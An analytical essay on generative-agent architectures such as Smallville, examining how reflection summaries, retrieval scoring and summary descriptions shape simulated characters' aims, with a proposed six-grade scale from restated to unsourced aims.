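# Whether reflection summaries in generative agents create new aims or only restate old ones

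## Generative agents, reflections and what counts as a new aim

A generative agent is a simulated character whose behaviour a language model generates. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives, called the prompt. The model keeps no record of what the character has done, so designers add a written memory and software that picks parts of it to put into each prompt. Every so often, the software also has the model draw general conclusions from the memory. These conclusions, called reflections, go back into the memory, where they can influence what the character does next.

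Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) presented this design in *Generative Agents* and used it to populate Smallville, a small video-game town that resembles The Sims and has houses, a college, a café and a pharmacy. The model gpt-3.5-turbo, which also powered ChatGPT at the time, wrote the behaviour of twenty-five agents over two full game days. The simulation took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. At each step the model writes a sentence such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails", and the game engine moves a figure on the map to match. Agents who meet can talk to each other in ordinary English. Park and colleagues describe agents as deciding things and going places, but they add that this is shorthand and that the behaviours "do not imply genuine agency".

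Each agent starts from a persona, a one-paragraph character description written by the designers. John Lin's persona makes him a shopkeeper at the Willow Market and Pharmacy who "loves to help people" and keeps looking for ways to make medication easier to get. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory, and he loves them very much. The rest is about neighbours and colleagues. John thinks his next-door neighbour Sam Moore is kind, has heard of Tamara Taylor but never met her, and likes to talk local politics with his friend Tom Moreno. The software splits the paragraph at its semicolons into ten phrases and stores each as a separate memory before the first morning begins. Only the opening phrase, about helping people and medication, reads much like a statement of purpose. Starting from these memories, the model has John get up, ask Eddy about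 a composition due that week, pass the news on to Mei and open the pharmacy counter by nine.

John's ten phrases are the first entries in his memory stream, a time-stamped list in ordinary language of everything the agent has observed, concluded and planned. Most later entries are observations, which record something the agent did or perceived, including what others said to it. Isabella, who works at the café, might have one observation about an empty refrigerator and another about a conversation with her friend Maria Lopez. A reflection is a general conclusion that the model draws from several entries and the software stores as another entry. Smallville's agents reflected two or three times a day. A plan, also stored as an entry, is a sequence of future actions, each with a place, a starting time and a duration.

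The list soon grows too long to fit into a prompt, so a step called retrieval selects the entries that score highest on recency, importance and relevance to the current situation. Many prompts also contain a summary description, a short paragraph about the agent that the software refreshes at intervals. It covers what Park and colleagues call the agent's "overall goals and disposition".

### A sentence about Klaus Mueller

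Park and colleagues include a reflection about Klaus Mueller, a sociology student: "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification." The model drew it from entries about his reading and writing. The reflection could be a finding about Klaus, or it could give him a goal.

Read as a finding, the reflection only describes what Klaus was already doing, as a biographer might. He was already working on a research paper, and he might well have continued if the sentence had never entered his memory. In an interview at the end of the two days, he introduced himself as a student with a passion for social justice who was researching the effects of gentrification on low-income communities.

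But the sentence also stays in the memory that Klaus's plans draw on. To explain planning, Park and colleagues give the example of Klaus, who is "dedicated in his research" and has a deadline approaching, so he may spend the day at his desk drafting his paper. One line of the example schedule has him reading and taking notes for three hours from nine in the morning. His dedication is a reason for this schedule. The memory stream doesn't store goals separately, so we can't tell from an entry's grammar whether it works as a goal.

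An aim here is an outcome or activity that an agent's plans are repeatedly organised around. Eddy Lin's plan for 13 February has classes at ten, work on his composition from one to five, dinner at half past five, then school assignments and bed. The finer plan for the afternoon includes a break to recharge his creative energy before he polishes the piece, so even the break serves the composing. If Eddy plans this block day after day and fits other activities around it, composing is one of his aims. Turning off a burning stove is not one of Isabella's aims, because it is a single reaction and nothing else in her day depends on it.

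This definition doesn't require Eddy to want anything, and we can leave the philosophical accounts of desire and intention for later. But the definition is hard to apply to a short simulation. In two game days, each agent makes very few daily plans, which are weak evidence that anything is organised around an aim "repeatedly".

### Goal generation before language models

Software agent researchers in the 1990s were already using the origin of a system's goals to test whether it was autonomous. *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) distinguishes objects, agents and autonomous agents. It defines a goal as a state of affairs to bring about in the environment, and an object becomes an agent when it serves somebody's goal. A coffee cup, for example, is an agent only while it holds someone's coffee. If every agent took its goals from another agent, the chain would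 never end, so some agents must generate their own goals, and these are the autonomous agents.

For Luck and d'Inverno, autonomous agents generate goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead to goals but are not goals themselves. Greed, for example, does not describe a state of affairs, but it may lead to the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno also imagine a factory robot motivated by achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates the goal of fitting tyres to cars, but when its power runs low it may replace that goal with recharging its batteries. They consider the robot autonomous because nobody imposed the new goal on it, and they treat autonomy as a property that an entity either has or lacks.

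An agent can be autonomous in this sense and still need help. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe distinguish the ability to generate one's own goals from independence of others, and point out that an agent can rely on someone else to reach a goal it set for itself.

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi set a stricter condition. His *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995) treats autonomy as a relation, always autonomy from something or someone. It distinguishes executive autonomy, roughly freedom over how to carry out a task, from motivational autonomy, which means having goals of one's own. In a commentary that Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012) published in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, he describes motivational autonomy as being guided by one's own internal motives, and "not just programmed from outside".

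John Lin meets Luck and d'Inverno's standard fairly well. "Loves to help people" is a passable motivation because it describes no particular state of affairs but can lead to goals that do. If the model turns it into a plan to shorten the pharmacy queue, John has generated a goal. Castelfranchi could object that the designers wrote the love of helping people into him. Castelfranchi's 2011 slides, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, class engineered motives as inborn or given, along with goals written in from outside. Goals can also come from learning, adoption from others, and reasoning that discovers a means to an existing end. These accounts therefore differ over how much credit a character deserves for goals that derive from a paragraph somebody else wrote, and a yes or no answer to "is this aim new?" would hide that difference.

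### Six grades of aim

Castelfranchi's list is a good start for sorting the aims of generative agents, but it makes only coarse distinctions among aims close to those the agent already had, and summaries of memories seem most likely to produce aims of that kind. The following scale distinguishes them more finely. All the examples are invented reflections about John Lin, to be compared with his persona.

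| Grade | What it means | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Restated aim | The persona or earlier records already contained the aim, in other words | "John Lin is devoted to making medication easy to get." |
| Strengthened aim | An existing aim gains time or priority over others | "John Lin now puts the pharmacy before his evenings at home." |
| Specified aim | A vague existing aim becomes definite | "John Lin wants to shorten the pharmacy queue." |
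| Derived means | The agent takes up a subgoal because it serves an existing aim | "John Lin needs Tom Moreno at the counter at noon so that customers wait less." |
| Adopted aim | The aim is absent from the persona but present in recorded events, usually because another agent had it | "John Lin wants to put on the Shakespeare reading that Ayesha Khan proposed to him." |
| Unsourced aim | Neither the persona nor the recorded events contain the aim, and it is not a means to anything found there | "John Lin wants to sail around the world." |

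The sentence about Klaus looks like a restated aim, but the wording alone can't show whether it restates the aim or strengthens it. It would count as strengthening the aim if Klaus planned more hours for his research paper after the software stored the sentence than he had before.

Specified aims and derived means are easy to confuse. A shorter queue is a specified aim, because achieving it is itself a way for John to help people. Getting Tom to the counter is a derived means. It helps nobody in itself, and if John stopped caring about the queue he would have no reason to ask. In his slides, Castelfranchi states the general principle that the value of a means derives from the value of its end. But he also lists a means becoming an end among the ways of acquiring new final goals.

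Something a little like that can happen in a generative agent by accident, because retrieval may return a subgoal without the entry that explains it. When Park and colleagues asked the agent Tom Moreno about a Valentine's Day party, he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella there, but wasn't sure that there was a party. That was a memory failure in one interview, but if an intention kept appearing in Tom's plans without its original purpose, it would no longer be a derived means.

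"Adopted" has a looser meaning here than in Castelfranchi's work. On the scale above, an aim counts as adopted if it came from recorded events. Castelfranchi says that an agent adopts another's goal when it takes on the goal only because it believes the other has it, and the adopted goal then depends on that belief. If Ayesha lost interest in Shakespeare, a John who had adopted her goal in Castelfranchi's sense would drop the reading. An agent in Smallville might continue anyway, because the entry about the reading stays in his memory.

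### New compared with what?

The older theory also contains a warning about the word "new". In a companion paper, Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models*, write out formally how an autonomous agent generates a goal. Each agent has a repository of known goals, the *goalbase*. The agent looks through it for the set of goals $gs \subseteq \mathit{goalbase}$ that would do most for its motivations, given the goals it is already pursuing, and adds that set to them:

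$$\mathit{goals}' = \mathit{goals} \cup gs, \qquad \mathit{goals}' \subseteq \mathit{goalbase}$$

The condition on the right means that an agent can never pursue a goal that was not in the repository from the start. A "generated" goal may be new relative to what the agent was doing a moment ago, but it was already in the goalbase, even though the paper defines autonomy as the self-generation of goals. It would be unfair to call this a mistake, because every mechanism that produces goals has to produce them out of something. Deciding whether an aim is new therefore requires a baseline, a stated body of material that the aim must go beyond.

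The narrowest way to judge whether a generative agent's aim is new is to compare it with the persona alone. By this measure, many aims count as new. In one Smallville demonstration, a user posing as John's inner voice told him that he was going to run against Sam Moore in the election. John decided to run and told his wife and son. His persona mentions an interest in local politics but no candidacy, so the aim counts as new even though a user had just dictated it. Isabella's intention to throw a party is not new, because the designers gave it to her at the start. Twelve other agents heard about the party and five came, and for those five the aim of attending would count as new even though they had only accepted an invitation. The measure also depends on how much the designers happened to write. If they had given John a single sentence, almost everything he later did would have gone beyond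 it.

At the other extreme, the baseline could include the persona, the recorded events and everything the language model learned in training. Park and colleagues base their whole design on the observation that language models encode a wide range of human behaviour from their training data. That range includes sailing round the world and nearly any other aim that can be put into plain English. Almost no aim would then be unsourced, and nobody could establish an exception without searching an enormous body of text for every paraphrase and ingredient of the aim. People would fail this test too. Someone who takes up sailing at fifty has usually heard of it before, but we still consider her aim new. The training-data baseline is better suited to asking whether a language model can come up with an aim that no human has ever had.

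That leaves the persona together with the recorded events as the baseline. It fits the question about reflections because it matches what the model is given when it reflects, which is entries from the agent's memory. If a conclusion contains an aim that cannot be traced to the persona or to anything that happened, the model added it. John's run for office is no longer new under this baseline because the user's command is part of the record, which seems right, but the wish to sail around the world still counts as new.

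We can also check whether an aim came from another agent, because the memory stream is readable text. Park and colleagues have already done this kind of search for information. By the end of the simulation, thirteen agents, including Isabella, knew about the party, and eight knew that Sam was running for mayor. For each agent who claimed to know, the researchers looked for the conversation in which the agent had heard the news, and they found no invented knowledge. The same search could separate adopted aims from unsourced ones, but it would take more judgement because an aim, unlike the date of a party, can be reworded as it passes from one agent to another.

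The memory stream also contains earlier reflections. If these counted as recorded events, an aim that the model made up on Monday would count as a restatement by Tuesday. The baseline should therefore consist of the persona and the observations, and anyone tracing an aim to an earlier reflection or plan has to trace that back to the baseline too.

Even observations depend partly on the model, because it writes the agents' actions and conversations. Suppose it has Klaus pick up a book about sailing one afternoon, though nothing in his memory explains why, and that evening's reflection concludes that he is keen on boats. Klaus may have a new aim, but it began when he picked up the book, and the reflection only put it into words. To credit a reflection with creating an aim, we need to know exactly which records the model was given when it wrote the conclusion.

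## How a reflection is produced, step by step

The software uses the model's ratings of how much each event matters to determine when a round of reflection is due. The model then reads the hundred latest entries in the agent's records and proposes questions about them. To answer those questions, the software retrieves entries from the records, which the model reads to write its conclusions.

### Scores and the trigger

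Whenever the software adds an entry to the memory stream, the model rates that entry's importance from 1 to 10. Park and colleagues ask it to "rate the likely poignancy" of the memory, giving brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model rated cleaning up a room a 2 and asking a crush out an 8.

"Generative Agents" describes a high score as marking what the agent believes to be important. But the prompt, which is printed in full, contains only the scale and the memory, and nothing about the agent's character. The model therefore rates how poignant the event would be for almost anybody. If Klaus Mueller found the one book that settled the argument of his paper, the model might well score it like an ordinary afternoon in the library, while asking Maria Lopez out would score four times as high as tidying a room. A score can't contain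 an aim, but it can favour one, because the scores later affect which records the model sees. The selection is thus influenced both by Klaus's persona and by a general idea of what matters in life that the model picked up in training.

The software adds up the scores of the latest events, and the agent reflects once the sum passes 150. If events score 3 on average, that takes about fifty events. Park and colleagues don't report the average, but 3 seems plausible. Agents reflect two or three times a day, which at that average would take roughly 100 to 150 events, or one every six to ten minutes of a sixteen-hour day. That roughly matches the agents' most detailed plans, which run in steps of five to fifteen minutes.

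The trigger determines only when reflection happens. Nineteen events that score 8 would set off a round, as would seventy-six that score 2. A finished project or a failed plan has no special effect unless the model rates it as poignant, although a person might well ask what to do next at such a point.

### Three questions about the last hundred records

The model now receives the hundred most recent entries. With fifty events between rounds, up to half of these entries were also in the previous batch, so a long project such as Klaus's paper keeps coming up. Park and colleagues give three sample entries: Klaus is reading a book on gentrification, he is talking to a librarian about his research project, and a desk at the library is unoccupied. The model is told to use "only the information above" and to name the "3 most salient high-level questions we can answer" about the subjects of the statements.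 Two example questions are what topic Klaus is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is.

The question about Klaus's passion already goes a little beyond the sample entries, which show him reading books and consulting librarians. A bored student with a deadline would do the same, and Klaus has a deadline. Asking what he is working on would not have assumed a passion. Once the question assumes one, the retrieved records will tend to look like answers to it. The assumption is easy to miss because a question makes no claim that anyone could mark as false.

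*The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) interprets the design differently, treating nearly every part of it as some kind of summary. It classifies this step as "extreme summarization", in which a hundred records are reduced to three topics that happen to be phrased as questions. It also cites earlier studies that found a close connection between summarizing a text and generating questions about it. If this interpretation is right, reflections should rarely create aims, because a faithful summary contains nothing that its source lacks. The word "only" in the prompt supports this view. But the paper reports no experiment, and a plain summary of reading and talking wouldn't have mentioned a passion.

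### Choosing the evidence

The software then uses each question as a search query over the whole memory stream. For every entry $m$ it computes

$$\mathit{score}(m) = \alpha_1\,\mathit{recency}(m) + \alpha_2\,\mathit{importance}(m) + \alpha_3\,\mathit{relevance}(m)$$

In Smallville all three weights are 1. Importance is the poignancy rating. Relevance is how close the entry is in meaning to the question. A language model turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and the software takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher for texts that are more alike. Recency starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by 0.995 for every game hour since the software last retrieved the entry. After one day it is $0.995^{24} \approx 0.89$.

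Before adding the three quantities, the software rescales each of them so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The software puts the entries with the highest totals into the prompt, as many as fit. Rescaling changes the recency scores considerably. Recency decays by only half a per cent an hour, but if the stalest entry is two days old and the freshest is brand new, an entry last retrieved a day ago has a recency score of about 0.47 after rescaling.

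Suppose the question is what Klaus is passionate about, and his memory contains a phrase from his persona that the software last retrieved a day ago. With a rescaled importance of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.9 (both invented), the phrase scores 1.87 in total. An empty desk that Klaus saw a moment ago gets the full 1 for recency, but nothing for importance and perhaps 0.2 for relevance, for a total of only 1.2. Retrieving the persona phrase resets its recency score to 1, so it would score 2.4 if the same question came up again immediately.

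Retrieval can therefore bring the persona back into a reflection even when the last hundred entries don't include it, which makes restatement more likely. It also favours memories that match what the question presupposed. A search for Klaus's passions returns his hours in the library, while a walk in the park resembles the question less and may never reach the model. Retrieval can thus make an existing aim look more dominant than it was in the agent's days, even though it writes no new sentences.

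The retrieved entries can include earlier reflections and plans as well as events, as Park (2024) notes in *Architecting Generative Agents*, a lecture for a Stanford course on simulated agents. Klaus's plan to read and take notes for three hours might then count as evidence of his dedication, whether or not he kept to it.

### Five insights with reasons

The model receives the retrieved entries as a numbered list of statements about Klaus. Park and colleagues print the first three: he is writing a research paper, he enjoys reading a book on gentrification, and he is talking with Ayesha Khan about exercising. The list is followed by the question "What 5 high-level insights can you infer from the above statements?" The model must cite by number the statements that support each insight. One result is the sentence about Klaus's dedication to his research on gentrification, for which the model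 cited statements 1, 2, 8 and 15, but not statement 3, about exercising.

This step can add more new content than any earlier one because the model may now infer things. The designers want some of these additions, such as the model noticing how much effort Klaus and Maria each put into research, in different fields, and concluding that they share an interest. They hope for this conclusion even though no single record contains it, and it gives Klaus a reason to choose to spend time with Maria.

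The request for five insights is a less obvious source of additions. The model has to produce all five even if the records support only two, and it may stretch the evidence for the rest. The open-source library LangChain contains a version of the algorithm that requests insights separately for each question. If the Smallville software does the same, a single round can add fifteen new sentences to an agent's memory.

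The citations make a reflection easier to check afterwards, but they constrain the model less than they appear to. A language model writes from left to right, and the format puts the insight before its reasons, so the model generates the citation numbers to fit a sentence it has already written. Park and colleagues describe no step that checks whether the cited statements support the insight. In LangChain's version, a programmer's comment lists extracting the links between memories and insights as a task for later.

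Feng and colleagues call this step "citation-based summarization" and compare it to writing the related-work section of a paper. The comparison fits, though perhaps not quite in the way they intended, because researchers rarely just report earlier work in such a section. They select and arrange it to show a gap that their own paper will fill, and they can do this while citing a source for every sentence.

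The prompts so far concern what an onlooker could answer or infer about the "subjects", and none asks the model to say what Klaus should want. Any aim in a reflection is therefore a by-product of description. This probably makes far-fetched aims less likely, but it doesn't exclude aims altogether, because a description of a person soon includes what he cares about. The model generated a question about Klaus's passion without being prompted to do so.

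Finally, the software stores each insight in the memory stream as a reflection, with pointers to the records that the model cited. The reflection gets its own importance score and is retrieved by the same criteria as an observation. In the list about Klaus, the statement that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification is an earlier reflection. It appears directly below the statement that he is writing a paper, and no label marks it as an inference.

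### From a library book to "highly dedicated"

Because the model can draw conclusions from earlier conclusions, the reflections form a tree. The observations are its leaves, and the thoughts above them become more and more abstract. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a tree for Klaus that ends in the notion that he is highly dedicated to his research. The records they quote are enough to reconstruct a plausible branch:

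| Entry | Kind | What it adds to the entry above |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus is reading a book on gentrification | Observation | |
| Klaus enjoys reading a book on gentrification | Reflection | A feeling about the activity |
| Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification | Reflection | A lasting commitment, and a link between the book and his research |
| Klaus is highly dedicated to his research | Reflection | A degree of commitment |

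Writing the paper and talking to the librarian support the same conclusion. The observation at the top of the table is equally true of a student who finds the book dull. The model added the enjoyment, then cited it as evidence in the sentence about dedication. Each step is a charitable inference, and a reader who saw only two neighbouring rows would hardly object to it.

It is less clear where Klaus's research came from. Park and colleagues print John Lin's persona but not Klaus's, so the evidence in their paper is indirect. Klaus introduces himself as a sociology student who is passionate about exploring different perspectives and is writing a research paper. Eddy Lin's planning prompt describes Eddy in much the same form, as a music student who loves to explore different musical styles and is working on a composition for class. Klaus also uses the phrase "the effects of gentrification in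 low-income communities" in three interview answers. Both facts suggest that the designers wrote the research into his persona.

The interview can't settle the matter because Klaus's memory by then also contained two days of reflections, and the phrase could have come from one of them. But his plan for 12 February, two days before the Valentine's Day party, already includes three hours for the research paper, so the project dates back at least to that day.

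His dedication to research on gentrification is a restated aim whether the designers or the model came up with the research, because the baseline includes his observations as well as his persona. The word "highly" doesn't make it a strengthened aim unless his plans also change. It isn't a specified aim either, because the sentences become vaguer at higher levels of reflection. They first mention the effects of gentrification in low-income communities, then just gentrification, and finally only "his research."

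This loss of detail is the one feature of the tree that could lead to something new. Klaus's work on a paper ends when he hands it in, but his dedication to research can continue. Suppose he finished the paper and then began studying prisons because a reflection in his memory described him as a highly dedicated researcher. Neither the reflection nor his earlier work would have mentioned prisons, but the reflection's broader wording would have made a second project likely.

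An example from Park's lecture may show a similar broadening: a reflection that Isabella enjoys "organizing events and making people feel welcome". The intention her designers gave her was about one party on one evening. To credit the reflection with the broader taste, we would need to know that the rest of her persona didn't already contain it, and to see her organise something else afterwards.

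Klaus's reflection tree is also a hand-picked example. Twenty-five agents that reflect two or three times a day for two days produce 100 to 150 rounds of reflection, and each round can yield several insights. Park and colleagues quote only a few of these, mainly to explain how the method works, and anyone choosing examples for that purpose would pick ones that follow sensibly from their evidence. The tree shows that a reflection can restate an aim, but it is little evidence of how often reflections do anything else.

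### Later reflection prompts

The basic design is still in use. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, review 74 recent studies of simulated societies and list memory, "reflection or summarization", planning and communication as the typical parts of an agent. The "or" suggests that either can fill the same role, which is close to the view of Feng and colleagues. If a designer chose plain summaries, the agent would no longer be instructed to infer, so it would have much less opportunity to produce new content.

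*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a reflection prompt for agents that do research in an environment called the Station. This prompt departs much further from the original. Every fifty ticks, the Station's unit of time, each mature agent must carry out a "meta-reflection", however much has happened since the last one. For three turns, the software replaces the agent's usual model with GPT-5.5. The prompt tells GPT-5.5 that it is no longer the agent but "an external human researcher, a leading expert in the field", reviewing the agent's past research and dialogue. The model must use "I" to mean the researcher and must not use the review to think about how to solve the task. The researchers chose GPT-5.5 because, in their experience, GPT agents are more rigorous and judge the value of research more neutrally.

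Smallville's prompts also take an outside view of the agent, but they only elicit a description, whereas the Station's reviewer is supposed to judge the quality of the work. If the reviewer concludes that a line of research isn't worth continuing, this bears on the agent's aims much more directly than a remark about dedication would. The reviewer's standards may also be new to the agent, since they can come from a different model's training and need not appear in the agent's records. But the review covers work the agent has already done, so its direct effect is more likely to be to make the agent give up an aim than adopt one.

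## How a stored reflection reaches the agent's plans

A stored reflection takes effect only when the software puts it back into a prompt. The software may retrieve the reflection directly when an agent has to respond to something. It may also draw on the reflection when writing the agent's summary description, the short paragraph at the top of many prompts, including the one that produces the day's plan.

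The timing of a reflection affects which plans it can influence. In the code that Park and colleagues released, each step of the simulation runs through perceiving, retrieving, planning, reflecting and acting, in that order. According to a programmer's comment, the software sets an agent's long-term plan at the start of a new day, so a reflection written at noon comes too late for that day's agenda. It may still influence the details, which the model fills in shortly before the agent gets to them, or lead to a change of plan if something unexpected happens. Otherwise, it can't affect the agent's plans until the next morning. In a simulation of two game days, only the second day's agenda can draw on reflections from the day before.

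### Reacting to a walk in the garden

Park and colleagues illustrate reactions with a scene from the afternoon of 13 February, when John Lin comes home early and sees his son Eddy taking a short walk. The software searches John's memory twice, once for his relationship with Eddy and once for what Eddy is doing. The model condenses the results into a few sentences for John's prompt, which describe Eddy as John's son, who has been working on a composition for his class and likes to walk around the garden when thinking about or listening to music. The prompt ends with the question of whether John should react, and the model's reply is that he could ask Eddy about the composition.

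The sentence about garden walks is the kind of generalisation that reflections contain, although it could also come from a persona. It gives John a reason to connect the walk with the music. When an agent reacts, the software regenerates its plan from that moment on, so one retrieved sentence can change the rest of that agent's day.

Both searches were about John's son, Eddy. A conclusion about John's own purposes would match neither search well, so this kind of retrieval mostly brings up what John has concluded about other people. Those conclusions can change how he treats Eddy, but a sentence that changes John's own aims will probably have to come from his summary description, which is at the top of the same prompt.

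### Three searches for a self-portrait

The software builds the summary description by searching the agent's memory three times, for the agent's "core characteristics", its "current daily occupation" and its "feeling about his recent progress in life". The model summarises the records that each search returns, and the software joins the three summaries to the agent's name, age and traits. Because many prompts need this description, the software stores a copy and updates it at regular intervals. In LangChain's version, the default interval is 3,600 seconds.

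Park and colleagues write that the summary covers an agent's "main motivational drivers", but none of the queries used to build it is about what the agent wants. An aim can enter the summary only as a characteristic, an occupation or a feeling. Reflections are likely to be retrieved for these queries because retrieval compares meanings, and "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research" is much closer to a core characteristic than "Klaus Mueller is reading a book on gentrification" is. Phrases from the persona have the same advantage. The summary therefore probably consists mainly of what the designers wrote and what the model has concluded, while most ordinary events affect it only through a reflection.

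Park and colleagues print only one result for the first query, and it looks like the designers' work. It describes Eddy as a music student who likes to try new styles and "is always looking for ways to expand his knowledge". John's persona also says he is "always looking for ways" to do something, in his case to make medication easier to get. Eddy's persona very likely had the same phrase, and the model repeated it almost unchanged, so it counts as a restated aim on the scale used here.

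### Four hours for a composition

Eddy's planning prompt for 13 February starts with his age (nineteen) and three innate traits (friendly, outgoing and hospitable). The sentences about his studies and his musical curiosity follow, and then two about his composition project and his classes. The last sentence of the summary says he is excited about the new composition "but he wants to dedicate more hours in the day" to it. The order matches the three searches, so this sentence is probably the result of the search for Eddy's feelings about his recent progress. If so, the model included a wish in its answer to a query about feelings.

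After the summary, the prompt lists what Eddy did on Tuesday 12 February. It then breaks off at the first item of Wednesday's plan, and the model has to complete the plan. The model writes a seven-item plan that has Eddy working on the composition all afternoon, from one to five. The software stores the plan and has the model divide it into hours and then into steps of five to fifteen minutes.

This is a strengthened aim. Eddy was already working on the composition, the summary adds that he should spend more time on it, and the plan sets aside four hours for it. It is unclear whether that is more than he spent on Tuesday, because Park and colleagues print only the first and last items of Tuesday's list. On Tuesday he was up by seven and got ready for bed around ten, and on Wednesday he gets up at eight and goes to bed by eleven. His day is no longer than before, so any extra time for composing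 must come from something else.

The wish may also not have come from a reflection. The designers may have written it into Eddy's persona, or the model may have added it while summarising. The summary mentions the composition even without the wish, so the model might have scheduled the afternoon for it anyway. A simple test would be to have the model complete the prompt a hundred times with the last sentence and a hundred times without it, and compare the hours given to the composition. Until someone does that, Eddy's case illustrates well how a conclusion can lead an agent to spend more time on an aim, but it is weaker evidence that a reflection did so here.

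The list of Tuesday's activities also ties Eddy to what he was already doing. Feng and colleagues note that the original paper doesn't explain how the software makes this list, and they assume that it searches for the agent's plan for the previous day. The list's format supports this assumption, since its entries have numbers and clock times, as a plan's do. LangChain's version also keeps daily summaries of the events in the agent's plan. If the list is Tuesday's plan, the model has a finished example in its prompt when it writes Wednesday's plan, and adding an aim means departing from that example.

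*Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), which modifies the design, describes the original slightly differently. In its account, the software puts relevant events directly into the planning prompt. The prompt that Park and colleagues print has no such events apart from Tuesday's list. If the software does sometimes add them, a reflection could reach the day's plan without passing through the summary.

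### How retrieval keeps an aim fresh

Recency decays only from a record's last retrieval, so a conclusion that the software uses often stays easy to retrieve. Take two invented records. One is a reflection that Eddy is devoted to his composition, which the software used an hour ago. The other is an observation that he enjoyed helping a classmate tune a guitar, which the software hasn't touched for 48 hours. With the decay factor of 0.995 per game hour, their recency values are

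$$0.995^{1} = 0.995 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.995^{48} \approx 0.79$$

Rescaling widens this modest gap. If the guitar is the least recent record in Eddy's memory and the most recent one is brand new, the reflection's recency score becomes about 0.98 and the guitar's becomes 0. To match the reflection's total, the guitar would have to be almost a full point ahead on importance and relevance combined. If the guitar scores 0.6 on importance and 0.8 on relevance, and the reflection scores 0.4 and 0.7, the guitar's total is 1.4 and the reflection's is 2.08, even though the guitar is more important and more relevant.

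The summary description adds to this advantage. Its three queries have the same wording every time, so a record is about as relevant at one renewal as at the next. Its importance doesn't change because the model rates each record only once. Only recency changes, and it favours the records the software retrieved last time. If the software renewed the summary every game hour, the recency of the records it kept retrieving would never fall below 0.995. A reflection that contains a new aim also starts with a recency of 1, so it has a fair chance of being retrieved at first. But if it isn't retrieved in the first few renewals, its recency falls while that of the retrieved records stays high.

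Eddy's own behaviour also reinforces the aims already in his summary. Because the summary mentions composing, his plan sets aside hours for it. Those hours add observations of him composing to his memory, and the next round of reflection draws on them. An aim he never acts on adds no such observations. Even if he had a talent for teaching the guitar and spent a pleasant half hour teaching a classmate, the software would not bring it up again unless a later question happened to match.

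When an agent's memory is still small, however, the prompt may have room for the guitar as well. The rescaling also has less effect in a long simulation. After thirty days, a never-retrieved record has a recency of about 0.03, so a two-day-old observation gets 0.78 after rescaling, only about 0.2 less than the reflection. A run as short as Smallville's therefore exaggerates the lead that a conclusion in current use has over something from two days ago. In a longer run, though, anything the software has not retrieved for weeks is still a full point behind.

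### Writing tomorrow's status

So far, an aim already in use is more likely to reach the agent's plans than a new one. A new aim would have a better chance if the software had the model write about the coming day before planning it. At least one later version of Smallville includes this step. *Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts the town to study how the threat of disease affects social life, using GPT-4.1-mini to write the behaviour of the twenty-five agents. In this version, the model is prompted to rewrite each agent's status for the next day, based on the agent's previous status, its thoughts and a note about its plans.

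This prompt is more likely to produce new aims than the request for insights. Insights inferred from numbered statements describe a person as he has been so far, whereas a status for tomorrow describes what will occupy him and is hard to write without mentioning an intention. The status can also be included in every prompt without having to be selected from hundreds of records. In Choi and colleagues' version, for instance, it is part of the input when the model rates how likely an agent is to start a conversation. And because the model writes each status from the one before, something it adds one evening could persist for days without any event to support it. This can't happen in LangChain's version, where the "status" field is for traits that the designer wants to keep unchanged.

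Choi and colleagues ran three pairs of simulations. The two simulations in each pair were identical until 11:59 p.m. on 13 February. In one, the agents then read a news article about swine flu, reflected on it and planned the next day. In the other, they went straight to planning. Isabella was due to hold her Valentine's Day party the following evening, and in the runs with the flu article an average of only 1.33 agents came to the café during party hours. Agents who had read the article also had fewer conversations and visited fewer places such as the park and the shops. In interviews, they said they were avoiding the disease.

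The article reports hospital admissions and deaths and warns that people without symptoms may be infectious, but it doesn't advise anyone to stay at home. If we assume that every character wants to stay healthy, avoiding the café is a derived means. But John's persona contains no such wish, so a strict reader could call the aim unsourced. The derived-means reading seems stronger to me than it would if the agents had simply become gloomy, though the model had to supply the wish for health. In the first run, Choi and colleagues also gave the agents an article about type 2 diabetes, and these agents did not cut back their social lives in the same way, so the caution was specific to a disease they could catch.

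The experiment can't show how much of this was due to reflection. The agents who reflected were also the only ones who had read the article, and the news alone might have kept them at home. A third group that read the article but planned without reflecting would separate the two effects. The agents also had only one day to act on their caution, which is too short to tell whether it would have remained central to their plans.

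Conversations also let the model revise an agent. In *Affordable Generative Agents*, the software updates the relationship and feeling between two agents after each dialogue, based on each agent's personal information, their earlier relationship, its impression of the other and what they talked about. The updated feeling could easily become a reason to help with the other agent's project, though it is not yet an aim.

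Even an ordinary conversation can add a purpose to the record. When John asks Eddy how the composition is going, Eddy replies that he has been taking walks around the garden to clear his head and get some inspiration. The part of Eddy's plan that Park and colleagues print includes only one short walk, during a break. The model may have turned that walk into a habit to produce a friendly answer. Once the software stores the conversation, the habit becomes part of Eddy's observations, and a later reflection can cite it as evidence of how he works.

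### Reflections that edit dispositions

Designers disagree about whether this is desirable. In *ID-RAG*, Platnick, Bengueddache and colleagues (2025) treat "identity drift" as a critical failure. They say generative agents struggle to stay coherent as their memory grows, and begin to ignore established beliefs and spread invented facts among themselves. They propose a retrieval method meant to keep the persona coherent over long tasks. By this standard, an aim that reflection added to Eddy could well be a fault to fix.

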